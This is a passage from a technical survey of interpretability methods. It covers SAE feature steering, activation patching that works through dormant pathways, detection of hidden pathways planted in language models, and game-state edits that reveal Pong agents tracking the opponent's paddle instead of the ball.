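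Arad and colleagues then used the output score to choose features for steering. They counted how many of a feature's 20 words appeared in a continuation of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5–0.6 for all features and 1.1–1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. This comparison is partly circular because the score and the count use the same list of words.

The benchmark AxBench provides a more independent test. A language model rates each steered text from 0 to 2 for whether it contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction, and the benchmark combines the three ratings. These are the results for an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B:

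| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, run by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report that scores improved by a factor of two to three, based on comparing the third row with the first. But their own run scored higher than the original even without feature selection. Compared with that run, selecting features multiplied the score by 1.9 in layer 20 and by 1.2 in layer 31. Prompting still worked far better than steering with the selected features.

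Jørgensen and Hansen found that the output score mattered less. They labelled features by matching their activity to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and selected the best matches. For several of the forums, these features steered the same model about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights. Leaving out the output score made results only modestly worse. In their experiments, knowing when a feature was active helped a good deal in predicting its effect. The kind of label may explain the difference, because a feature that follows the topic of a whole post should be more likely to influence the next sentence than one that detects a single word.

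### One feature in many contexts

Steering tests often use only a few neutral prompts, and a feature may behave differently elsewhere. The ablations that Hoang and colleagues published in July 2026, which rarely had consistent effects, therefore matter for steering too. Let $\Delta^{(c)}$ be the list of changes in all word scores when they remove a feature in context $c$. The removal always moves the activations along the same decoder column. But later layers combine this change with the rest of the prompt, so $\Delta^{(c)}$ can point in a different direction each time. One of their measures is the average similarity between the effects in two contexts:

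$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} \cos\big(\Delta^{(a)}, \Delta^{(b)}\big)$$

A value of 1 means the feature changes the word scores in the same proportions in all $n$ contexts. A value near 0 has several possible causes, including effects in opposite directions that cancel out.

One study compared two groups of features in Gemma 2 2B. The first group helps with facts, such as which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 features in this group with enough data, 25 had a single consistent direction of effect. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the type of SAE, had effects that varied within a small number of directions.

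The other group is active when the model performs an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word that appeared earlier. Only 3 of 239 combinations of feature and task in this group had a consistent direction. But in a task where certain trigger words determine the answer, removing nine of these features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing other, similarly active features left it at 94% on average. The words these features support change with the prompt, so a test that uses a fixed list of words, like the output score, could easily miss their effect.

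These numbers come from one layer of one model, and many features in both groups had effects with no identifiable shape. The numbers are still a reason to steer across many contexts.

### Clamping features while a robot acts

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) combines labels and steering for agents. Its method, MIND, explains policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The main steering experiments used one such policy, OpenVLA, in a simulator.

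People did not name the features by looking at top examples. Before examining any activations, Ahmed and colleagues fixed a list of concepts, such as "the gripper holds the bowl" or "the arm moves up next". The simulator recorded which concepts were true in each frame. A feature could receive a name only if it met three conditions:

1. The concept was true in at least 90% of the cases where the feature was active.
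2. The feature was active in at least 5% of the cases where the concept was true.
3. The feature was active at least 50 times.

If several concepts qualified, the feature got the one whose cases it covered best. The name then had to meet the same conditions on new starting positions and on a task not used to train the SAE or choose names. These conditions strictly test one half of an activation claim, that the feature is active *only* when the concept is true. They are lenient about whether the feature is active every time the concept is true, because a feature can keep its name while missing up to 95% of the concept's occurrences.

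Ahmed and colleagues then clamped one feature at a time to 1.5 times its highest recorded activation at every step while the policy controlled the arm on the new task. They did this for fourteen motion concepts, counting the same motion separately in each of three groups of tasks. If no feature's name held up for a motion, they used the feature that matched the motion best. They measured the share of steps in which the arm's action was in the named direction. As controls, they clamped other features to 1.5 times their own highest activations and added random vectors of the same length as the tested push.

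| Task group and motion | No clamp | Named feature | Other features | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, forward or back ($+x$) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Goal, sideways ($+y$) | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Goal, turn | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Spatial, down | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Object, down | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

For twelve of the fourteen concepts, the share rose from 0.00–0.25 to 0.92–1.00, and for these twelve the controls never raised it by more than 0.08. Within twenty steps, the clamped arm was 5–22 cm from where it would otherwise have been. The two exceptions, shown in the last two rows, were both for moving down. Pushing along the combined direction of all the features named for that motion raised both shares to 1.00, so a single feature was probably too small a unit there.

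The controls rule out the possibility that any push of this size would move the arm in the named direction. Ahmed and colleagues used the correct labels to fit directions to the recorded motions, and these directions reached 0.95–1.00 on the twelve concepts. Single SAE features steered about equally well, although the SAE had learned them without labels.

### Able to cause an output, but not its usual cause

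Ahmed and colleagues take these results to mean that the policy acts through the named features. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that successful steering confirms a feature's label as the "ground truth". In both studies, the labels were based on when the features were active, so it is impressive that they also predicted the effects of steering. But steering shows only that a feature can cause the output at the chosen strength, and the model may normally produce that output in another way.

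In an invented example, a Pong agent moves its paddle up whenever

$$0.4\,b + o > 1$$

Here $b$ is a feature that is active when the ball is high. Its value varies between 0 and 2. The other feature, $o$, is 2 when the opponent's paddle is high and 0 otherwise.

| Value of $b$ | Opponent low ($o = 0$) | Opponent high ($o = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ablated) | 0, no move up | 2, up |
| 2 (normal maximum) | 0.8, no move up | 2.8, up |
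| 3 (clamped at 1.5 times the maximum) | 1.2, up | 3.2, up |

Clamping the ball feature sends the paddle up every time, so the feature is sufficient to move the paddle at this strength. In normal play, though, even the feature's highest value is too small to affect the agent's choices, and the agent follows the opponent instead. Ablating the feature, or clamping it at values that occur in normal play, would show this. The clamps on the robot policy also exceeded the features' recorded range, so those features may not influence the policy at normal values either. Pushing a feature up also cannot show whether the policy needs it.

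In real networks, interventions can succeed at many different places. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tried to control how truthful a language model's answers were by picking 24 attention heads at random and searching for the best intervention on each. Editing any one of five of these heads worked as well as editing sixteen heads together, but a probe could not read truthfulness well from any of the five. Success at one of these heads is therefore poor evidence that the model normally handles truthfulness there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already warned that a successful edit does not show that the edited component is necessary, or even the best one to edit.

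### When steering fails

A failed test is just as easy to overinterpret. The label may accurately describe when a feature activates, even if later layers don't use that feature or use it only in combination with others. Other parts of the network may also counteract the steering. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, describes this in a Qwen model. Some components push towards writing a minus sign, but other layers counteract them, and steering doesn't change those layers. As a result, steering succeeds only some of the time, even though the researchers have found the right components.

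Ahmed and colleagues tested a second robot policy, called π0.5. In simulation, clamping the feature named for movement along $+x$ lowered the share of steps in that direction from 0.36 to 0.06, while clamping random features gave a share of 0.48. The feature affected the arm's movement, but its effect was the opposite of what its name suggests.

Ahmed and colleagues computed which small change to the activations would push the action most strongly towards each named movement. All nine named features they checked pointed somewhat away from that change. Directions fitted with the correct labels did too, so the naming procedure was not at fault. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the reversal to the way π0.5 encodes its decisions, but this does not explain why it happens.

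They also clamped a feature that pointed *along* the change for $+x$. The share of steps towards $+x$ rose to 1.00, and the robot stopped completing its task. Of the concepts, this feature best matched movement towards $-x$, but not well enough to satisfy the naming rule. Someone who judged names by steering alone would reject the name "$+x$" for the first feature, although the policy was about to move towards $+x$ in more than 90% of the cases where that feature was active.

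## Interventions that give the expected result by an unnatural route

The clamps on the robot policy pushed its features beyond their recorded range. Any internal intervention can create an off-distribution activation, and later layers may respond to it through a pathway that plays no part on ordinary inputs. The output then matches the label's prediction for the wrong reason. (Edits to an agent's environment have an analogous problem if they create states that could never occur.)

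Patching can also produce unnatural activations, even though every patched value comes from a real input. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose all the activations for one class lie in a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Patching the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$, both on the disc's edge, gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, about $1.41r$ from the centre. The paper also reports that three common methods moved language models' activations away from their usual distribution: adding the difference between two class averages, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and patching along learned directions. Because this happens so often, it is not enough on its own to disqualify an experiment.

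### A patch that opens a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a patch can succeed along a direction that the network does not normally use. The direction is a sum of two others:

- A *disconnected* direction varies with the input but has no effect on anything downstream.
- A *dormant* direction can change the output but normally has the same value on every input.

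Their toy network takes a number $x$, computes three activations $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. The output therefore equals $x$, and $h_3$ carries the signal. The activation $h_1$ also equals $x$, but it is disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it. The activation $h_2$ is dormant because it is always 0.

Take a base input of 1 and a source input of 5. In the plane of $h_1$ and $h_2$, their activations are $(1, 0)$ and $(5, 0)$. Now patch along the diagonal, $d = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two points differ by $(4, 0)$, and the component of this difference along $d$ is $4/\sqrt{2}$. Adding that much of $d$ to the base gives

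$$(1, 0) + \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (1, 0) + (2, 2) = (3, 2)$$

Normal activations all lie on the horizontal axis, but the patch turns a horizontal difference into a vertical one. With $h_3$ still at 1, the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same output the source input would give.

| Patched from the source | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
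| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Diagonal of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

This is a problem for anyone who labels a direction from examples. Activation along the diagonal rises steadily with $x$ because of the disconnected half of the direction, so the top-activating examples suggest the label "size of the input". The patch seems to confirm this label, but its effect comes from the dormant half.

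Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The heads that steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name do so mainly by signalling its position. Earlier work had found that an MLP layer between these heads and the Name Movers contributes little. This layer has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions are disconnected from its output.

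To find a direction for name position, they used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn the direction along which patching best produces the expected output. They ran DAS in the MLP layer and in the residual stream just after that layer, which all output from earlier layers at that position must pass through. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A 100% reduction would make the two logits equal.

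| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

(In the residual stream, "disconnected" means only that the three main Name Movers do not read it.)

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the original answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect vanished after the disconnected part of the direction was removed. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect after the same removal, as expected of a direction that the model uses.

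The MLP direction also worked on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, so it was not a product of memorised prompts. Makelov and colleagues also found such a direction after they replaced the layer's weights with random ones, so the direction can work even when the layer has learned nothing about names. In GPT-2 XL, they found similar directions that make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They argue that this mechanism explains why researchers can edit a fact in layers that do not store it.

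### The reply and what it establishes

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" because a reasonable explanation can meet the same definition. Real activations vary along disconnected directions as well as effective ones, so a direction that follows this variation will usually have a disconnected part.

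Even $h_3$ in the toy network has one. Its direction splits into a part that affects the output and a part that does not:

$$(0, 0, 1) = (0,\ 0.4,\ 0.2) + (0,\ -0.4,\ 0.8)$$

Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with the effective part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. By that standard, the direction that carries the signal would count as an illusion.

The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the effective part at its short length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues patch along the whole line on which that part lies, which amounts to rescaling it to length 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would widen the gap, but working through the patch shows that it closes it:

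| Direction | Whole direction | Effective part, not rescaled | Effective part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_3$ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Diagonal of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Neither version of the test distinguishes the diagonal from other directions. The toy network's output depends on only one direction, so the effective part of every direction lies along the same line. The example shows that a disconnected part is not proof of an illusion, but it does not refute the test used in GPT-2, because the layer's output there has 768 dimensions.

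Makelov and colleagues also concede a more basic problem, that we can call the diagonal illusory only if we treat the original neurons as the proper units. If we describe the toy network's activations in rotated coordinates, the diagonal carries the signal, and the other two coordinates become a disconnected one and a dormant one. For GPT-2, the corresponding assumption is that an MLP layer is a meaningful unit. Someone could still say that the layer contains two name-position signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the same would have to be true of nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a network.

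Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. Patching along the MLP direction made GPT-2 write the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Their earlier work on another model reached about 85%. They point out that the logit difference can halve without changing behaviour, for example if a name's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%.

That example understates the effect in GPT-2. The model's odds for the right name are normally about 33 to 1, and cutting a typical logit difference by 46.7% lowers them to about 6 to 1. This shift is large, though it rarely changes the answer. Makelov and colleagues add that four heads supply the position signal, so patching any single component would rarely flip the name.

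The objection to the factual experiments is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it only had to learn to return the source's answer. Wu and colleagues doubt that it would work for any other fact. In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say that the effect appears strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. Geiger co-wrote both that version and the reply. The name-position result, however, held on new prompts.

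The two groups hardly disagree about the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2, patches along the learned direction gave the predicted name in 4% of cases in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues have shown that a patch along a learned direction can work where the network does not normally use the information. The best evidence is that patching the whole layer failed, while patching along a learned direction worked even with random weights. Wu and colleagues have shown that looking for a disconnected part is not enough to identify such cases, and that there was little evidence for how common they are.

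### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues call the gap between altered and normal activations *divergence*, and distinguish harmless from harmful cases. Divergence is harmless to a claim if whatever is unnatural doesn't affect the later computation. Suppose later layers use only the sign of an activation $b$, which is normally 2 when another activation $a$ is low and 6 when $a$ is high. Patching $b = 2$ into a run with a high $a$ creates a combination that never occurs normally, but the output stays the same because $b$ is still positive.

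For a harmful case, they construct a network in which four activations feed three units:

$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$

$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5) \qquad\qquad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network answers "A" if the sum of the units is positive and "B" otherwise. To change the answer from "B" to "A", an experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

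| Activations | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Normal A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Normal B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Normal B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | **0.5** | A |
| Second B, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both shifts give the expected answer, but the first does so only through $u_3$, which is inactive on every normal input. The result supports the claim that this shift can make the network answer A, but not a claim about how the network normally arrives at A. Whether divergence is a problem therefore depends on the claim being tested.

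A hidden pathway may also have effects that the experimenter misses. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, which normally appears only when a signal from the context exceeds 1. After the first shift, a signal above 0.75 is enough. An experimenter who tested only contexts with weaker signals would not detect this change.

They suggest adding a penalty to DAS that keeps patched activations close to averages of real ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. But they warn that even a small divergence may activate a hidden pathway, and they don't offer a general way to recognise the harmful cases.

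### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

Nobody knows which successful interventions on a real network worked for the right reason. Liu and Chen therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026): GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that", and between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet".

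A planted unit computes

$$\text{ReLU}(u \cdot \tilde{x} - b)$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the input to a later MLP layer and $u$ is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold $b$ slightly above the highest value of $u \cdot \tilde{x}$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit therefore stays at zero on all of them and leaves the model's answers unchanged, but an intervention can push it over the threshold. They planted 24 units at a time, in one of four forms:

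- *Silent:* new units that act directly on the scores of possible next words.
- *Hijack:* units that each drive one existing neuron.
- *Distributed:* units that drive 64 existing neurons.
- *In-range:* units that drive 128 existing neurons but keep each within its normal range, so only the combination is unusual.

The experiment covered 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. Each intervention that gave the expected answer was repeated with the planted pathways switched off. If the expected answer then disappeared, the intervention had worked through those pathways, which were the wrong route.

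On the gender task, Liu and Chen found that wrong-route successes usually lay closer to normal activations than genuine successes did, so distance from normal was a poor way to detect them. They tested two measures, distance to the nearest normal activation and distance from the local pattern of normal activations. Both had an AUROC of 0.21–0.46. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-route success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change in activation change the decision, while a genuine success often requires a larger one.

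Reversing the score would not solve the problem, because the same two distances scored 0.47–0.62 on the verb task in the Pythia models, so closeness to normal was not a warning sign there. Two other, more elaborate measures sometimes did well, but their scores varied widely between models and tasks.

### Testing the route downstream

Liu and Chen's alternative, *Hidden-Pathway Contribution* (HPC), examines what the altered activation does to later layers:

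1. Record the range of each later MLP neuron over normal runs that end in the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end.
2. Repeat the intervention, but clamp every neuron to its range. A value inside the range stays as it is, and one outside moves to the nearest limit.
3. Measure how much of the preference for the answer disappears.

If $D$ is the logit difference after the intervention and $D_{\text{clamped}}$ is the logit difference with the ranges enforced, then

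$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \text{sign}(D)\,(D - D_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median of } |D| \text{ in normal runs}}$$

For example, if clamping reduces the logit difference from 4 to 1 and the normal median is 3, HPC is 1. Activity outside the usual ranges then contributes 3 to the logit difference, as much as the entire normal median.

For the silent, hijack and distributed pathways, HPC had an AUROC of 0.82–1.00 in every model and on both tasks. Liu and Chen treat this as a sanity check, because these pathways push individual neurons out of range, which is what the test detects. For silent units, clamping is almost the same as switching the pathway off.

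In-range pathways are harder, since clamping each neuron separately cannot detect an unusual combination. Liu and Chen therefore tried a variant that first moves each later layer's activations towards the pattern of their 30 nearest normal neighbours. These are the AUROC values for in-range pathways:

| Model | Gender, clamping | Gender, with neighbours | Verb, clamping | Verb, with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
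| GPT-2 small | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The variant helps in most cases, but neither version works for the gender task in GPT-2 or Qwen. Some of these values are rough. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-route successes fell from 246 to 66, and one detector's AUROC changed by 0.21.

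### Suspect successes in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied HPC to the original models and counted a success as suspect if its HPC exceeded 1. For ordinary patching, class-average shifts and DAS, suspect cases averaged at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and Qwen had almost none.

They also tried a restricted DAS, which cannot use the direction that normal DAS finds or the directions in which activations vary most. If these exclusions remove the genuine signal, any success must come from elsewhere. In Pythia-6.9B, with only the most variable direction excluded, restricted DAS still succeeded in 24–33% of cases, depending on the task. None of these 2,232 successes was suspect. This supports the view of Wu and colleagues that a genuine signal can span many directions.

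In Qwen, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task were suspect with one variable direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four, or about 30% in both cases. On the gender task, the share was 12–14%. All of these cases came from interventions at the last word of the prompt that drove normally active neurons out of their usual ranges. Liu and Chen call them candidates because Qwen has no planted pathway that they could switch off. Later layers may also have reacted to the clamping itself, which would inflate HPC.

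The low counts elsewhere are evidence against only some kinds of pathway. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80–94% of wrong-route successes when individual neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6% when they did not. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last position, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention heads.

### Why learned directions need this check most

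DAS searches for a direction that produces the expected output, and researchers then cite that output as evidence for the direction. If a hidden pathway is the easiest way to get the output, the search is likely to find it. Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with planted silent, hijack or distributed pathways. On the gender task, the planted pathways supplied more than half of the margin in 81–100% of the successes. On the verb task, where the models' own signal is stronger, they did so in at most 7% of the successes in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen.

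Penalizing unusual activity in later layers can also steer the search away from such routes. When Liu and Chen added this penalty in GPT-2, the share of successes on the gender task that depended mainly on planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to below 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. With restricted DAS, however, the remaining successes on that task still came almost entirely from the planted pathways.

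A neuron or SAE feature labeled from its top-activating examples is less likely to have this problem, because nobody chose its direction for its effect on the output. SAE training should also discourage dormant directions, because the SAE learns to reconstruct normal activations, and a decoder column with a dormant part would add an error whenever the feature was active. This is an inference from how SAEs work, since Liu and Chen did not test SAE features, but their results for Qwen fit it. At the site where suspect cases appeared, they found none among ordinary patches or class-average shifts, 2 among 808 DAS successes, and many more when they restricted the search.

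A fixed feature loses some of this advantage when the experimenter searches for the strength that gives the best result, or searches thousands of features for the one that steers best. Both searches select for the expected output. A high strength can also push later neurons out of their normal ranges, even if the feature's direction is natural. Clamping those neurons to their normal ranges would be a useful check on the robot features held at 1.5 times their recorded maximum.

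## Changing the environment's state to test a claim about an agent

Experimenters who overwrite part of a network can't be sure that the later layers respond as they would in normal play. Changing the game's state instead avoids part of this problem, because the network computes every activation itself from the screen. These tests suit claims about behaviour, such as the impression that a Pong agent's paddle follows the ball.

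### From an impression to a test

A game program stores its state as a set of numbers, such as positions, speeds and the score, and draws each frame from them. If researchers can edit these numbers, they can test a claim in five steps:

1. *Turn the impression into a claim that could prove false.* "The agent understands the ball" rules nothing out. "The paddle moves towards the ball's height, wherever the opponent is" does.
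2. *Choose one property to change*, on which the claim and its rivals disagree.
3. *Edit that property in the stored state* and let the program redraw the frame. Painting over the screen could leave fragments of the old paddle, and the game would still calculate collisions from its old position.
4. *Let the agent act*, for one step or for many.
5. *Compare its actions or reward* with an unedited run from the same state and with a control edit, a change of similar size to something that should not matter.

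In an invented Pong frame, the agent's paddle is at height 50, the ball is at 70 and will arrive at 80, and the opponent's paddle is also at 70. The table shows which way each of the three rules that fit the clips would move the agent's paddle.

| Edit | Follow the ball | Go where the ball will arrive | Copy the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Up | Up | Up |
| Move the opponent to 20 | Up | Up | **Down** |
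| Redirect the ball to arrive at 30 | Up | **Down** | Up |
| Control: change the displayed score | Up | Up | Up |

One frame settles little, so the researcher repeats the edits in many states. Let $e(s)$ be state $s$ after the edit and $c(s)$ the same state after the control edit. A simple measure is

$$\text{effect} = P\big(\pi(e(s)) \neq \pi(s)\big) - P\big(\pi(c(s)) \neq \pi(s)\big)$$

where $P$ is the share of tested states. If moving the opponent changes the action in 62% of states and changing the score does so in 8%, the effect is 54 percentage points. The control is necessary because any change to the picture may tip a close decision. The direction of the change matters as well. To support the copying rule, the paddle has to move towards the opponent's new height, not just somewhere else.

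Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, developed this method for agents that play Atari games. They sort changes to the picture by what else changes with it:

| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept in the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for people to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Mirroring the scene across a line of symmetry |
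| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Teleporting the player to a new position |

In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that unintentionally changes more than its target. Teleporting the player changes its distance to every enemy and every wall, so a change in behaviour could have many causes. Whether an edit is fat-hand depends on the claim being tested. Mirroring the screen doesn't affect the claim that the agent aims at gaps in the wall, but it would be a fat-hand edit for a claim about the left side of the screen.

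### Testing claims from saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues tested claims drawn from *saliency maps* rather than policy summaries. A saliency map is a heat map laid over a frame to show which regions matter to the agent. One way to make it is to blur a small region, measure how much the network's output changes, and repeat this across the frame. Each blur is also an intervention, but it only distorts the image, producing frames that the game could never render.

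To make claims from these maps testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form:

$$\{\text{concepts}\}\ \text{are salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned}\ \{\text{representation}\},\ \text{resulting in}\ \{\text{behaviour}\}$$

Their survey suggests that such discipline was rare. Of the 90 papers they looked through, 11 made a total of 46 claims based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims were explanations of what the agent was doing, and only three came with experimental evidence. For one of those three, the researchers just watched the agent play more games, while for the other two they changed the game. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers placed an extra pellet beside a route from training, and the agent left it and kept to the route. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before. Some of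 the other claims would be hard to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own using ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set every part of the state.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Agents sometimes open a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it. If so, the tunnel should stay salient when the whole wall is moved sideways. Instead, its saliency fell when the wall moved left and rose when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern, so the saliency depended on location and not just on the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues infer that agents do not aim at every possible tunnel, but they compared saliency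 maps rather than shots, so the test does not show where the agent aims.

In the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. One explanation was that the agent used the score to guide its route, since the game is deterministic and a given score always corresponds to the same point on a practised path. Atrey and colleagues reset the score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. All four edits lowered the reward, usually because the agent died early. The saliency of the score hardly changed, so the saliency maps did not reflect large differences in behaviour.

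The score has no effect on the rules of Amidar, so the lower rewards show that the agent's choices depend on it. This also makes the score a bad choice for a control edit. The lower rewards don't show that the agent uses the score as a guide, because a score that counts down from 3,000 never occurs in normal play and may disrupt the network. A more specific test, analogous to activation patching but applied to the environment, would display the score from a later point on the same route and check whether the agent makes the turn it normally makes there.

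In Amidar, enemies close to the player seemed more salient, as if the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, one type of saliency map showed no consistent pattern. Another type showed a modest one, with correlations of −0.19 to −0.32 between an enemy's distance and its saliency. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, a clear relation remained for only one of the five, and it was weak (−0.13). They again measured saliency, not the agent's behavior, so the agent may still have avoided nearby enemies.

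### The Pong agents that followed the opponent

One of the 46 claims in the survey was a suspicion from 2017 that a Pong agent had overfitted to its opponent. No experiment accompanied the claim, but later researchers ran one. Pong's program moves the opponent up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below, so the opponent's height predicts the ball's height well, and an agent can play well by watching either.

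Atari's source code is not public, so *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) edited the console's memory while the game ran. This requires knowing which value the game uses. Pong stores the opponent's height in two places. The game overwrites changes to one of them at the next step, but changing the other works. Whenever the ball was flying towards the agent, the edit reset the opponent to its previous height, so it stood still until the agent had returned the ball.

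A larger study followed, by Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They tested six kinds of agent that play from the screen, each trained only on the original games, and also recruited people. To compare players, they measured the change in score relative to a player that acts at random:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{edited}} - R_{\text{edited}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

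$M$ is the player's score and $R$ is the random player's score, which is −20.6 in both versions of Pong. Scores range from −21 to 21. The last column shows the formula's result for the published averages.

| Player | Original | Opponent frozen | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
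| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

Five of the six kinds of agent went from winning to losing heavily. The ball was as visible as before, so an agent that tracked it should have still played well. Saliency maps would not have revealed the problem, because they highlight the ball and both paddles. The edited game is not too hard to learn. In the 2024 study, PPO agents trained on it scored 18.1, while those trained on the original game fell from 16.0 to −12.6 when the opponent froze.

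The 55% rise in the human score is only three points, because the people were beginners who originally scored only about five points above the random player. Even so, all five kinds of agent that collapsed scored below these beginners against the frozen opponent, at −13 to −18.

Freezing the opponent shows that these agents depend on its movement, but not quite that they copy its height, since they may fail because a motionless opponent is unfamiliar. Delfosse and colleagues describe earlier work in which agents also failed when the opponent was invisible, so the failures are less likely to be a quirk of the freezing edit. The most direct test would be to put the opponent at different heights, as in the invented table, and see whether the agent's paddle moves to the same height.

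The shortcut is not inevitable either. IMPALA's score fell only slightly, and two versions of PPO that saw only the game's objects, with the background masked out, still scored 12 against the frozen opponent.

### Easier games, lower scores

A lower score after an edit may mean only that the game has become harder. When Delfosse and colleagues disabled one of the player's arms in Boxing, PPO's score fell from 91 to 2, but people's scores also fell, from 1 to −13. Blüml and colleagues therefore tested the agents on about 30 edits across 17 games, concentrating on edits that should make a game easier or leave it equally hard.

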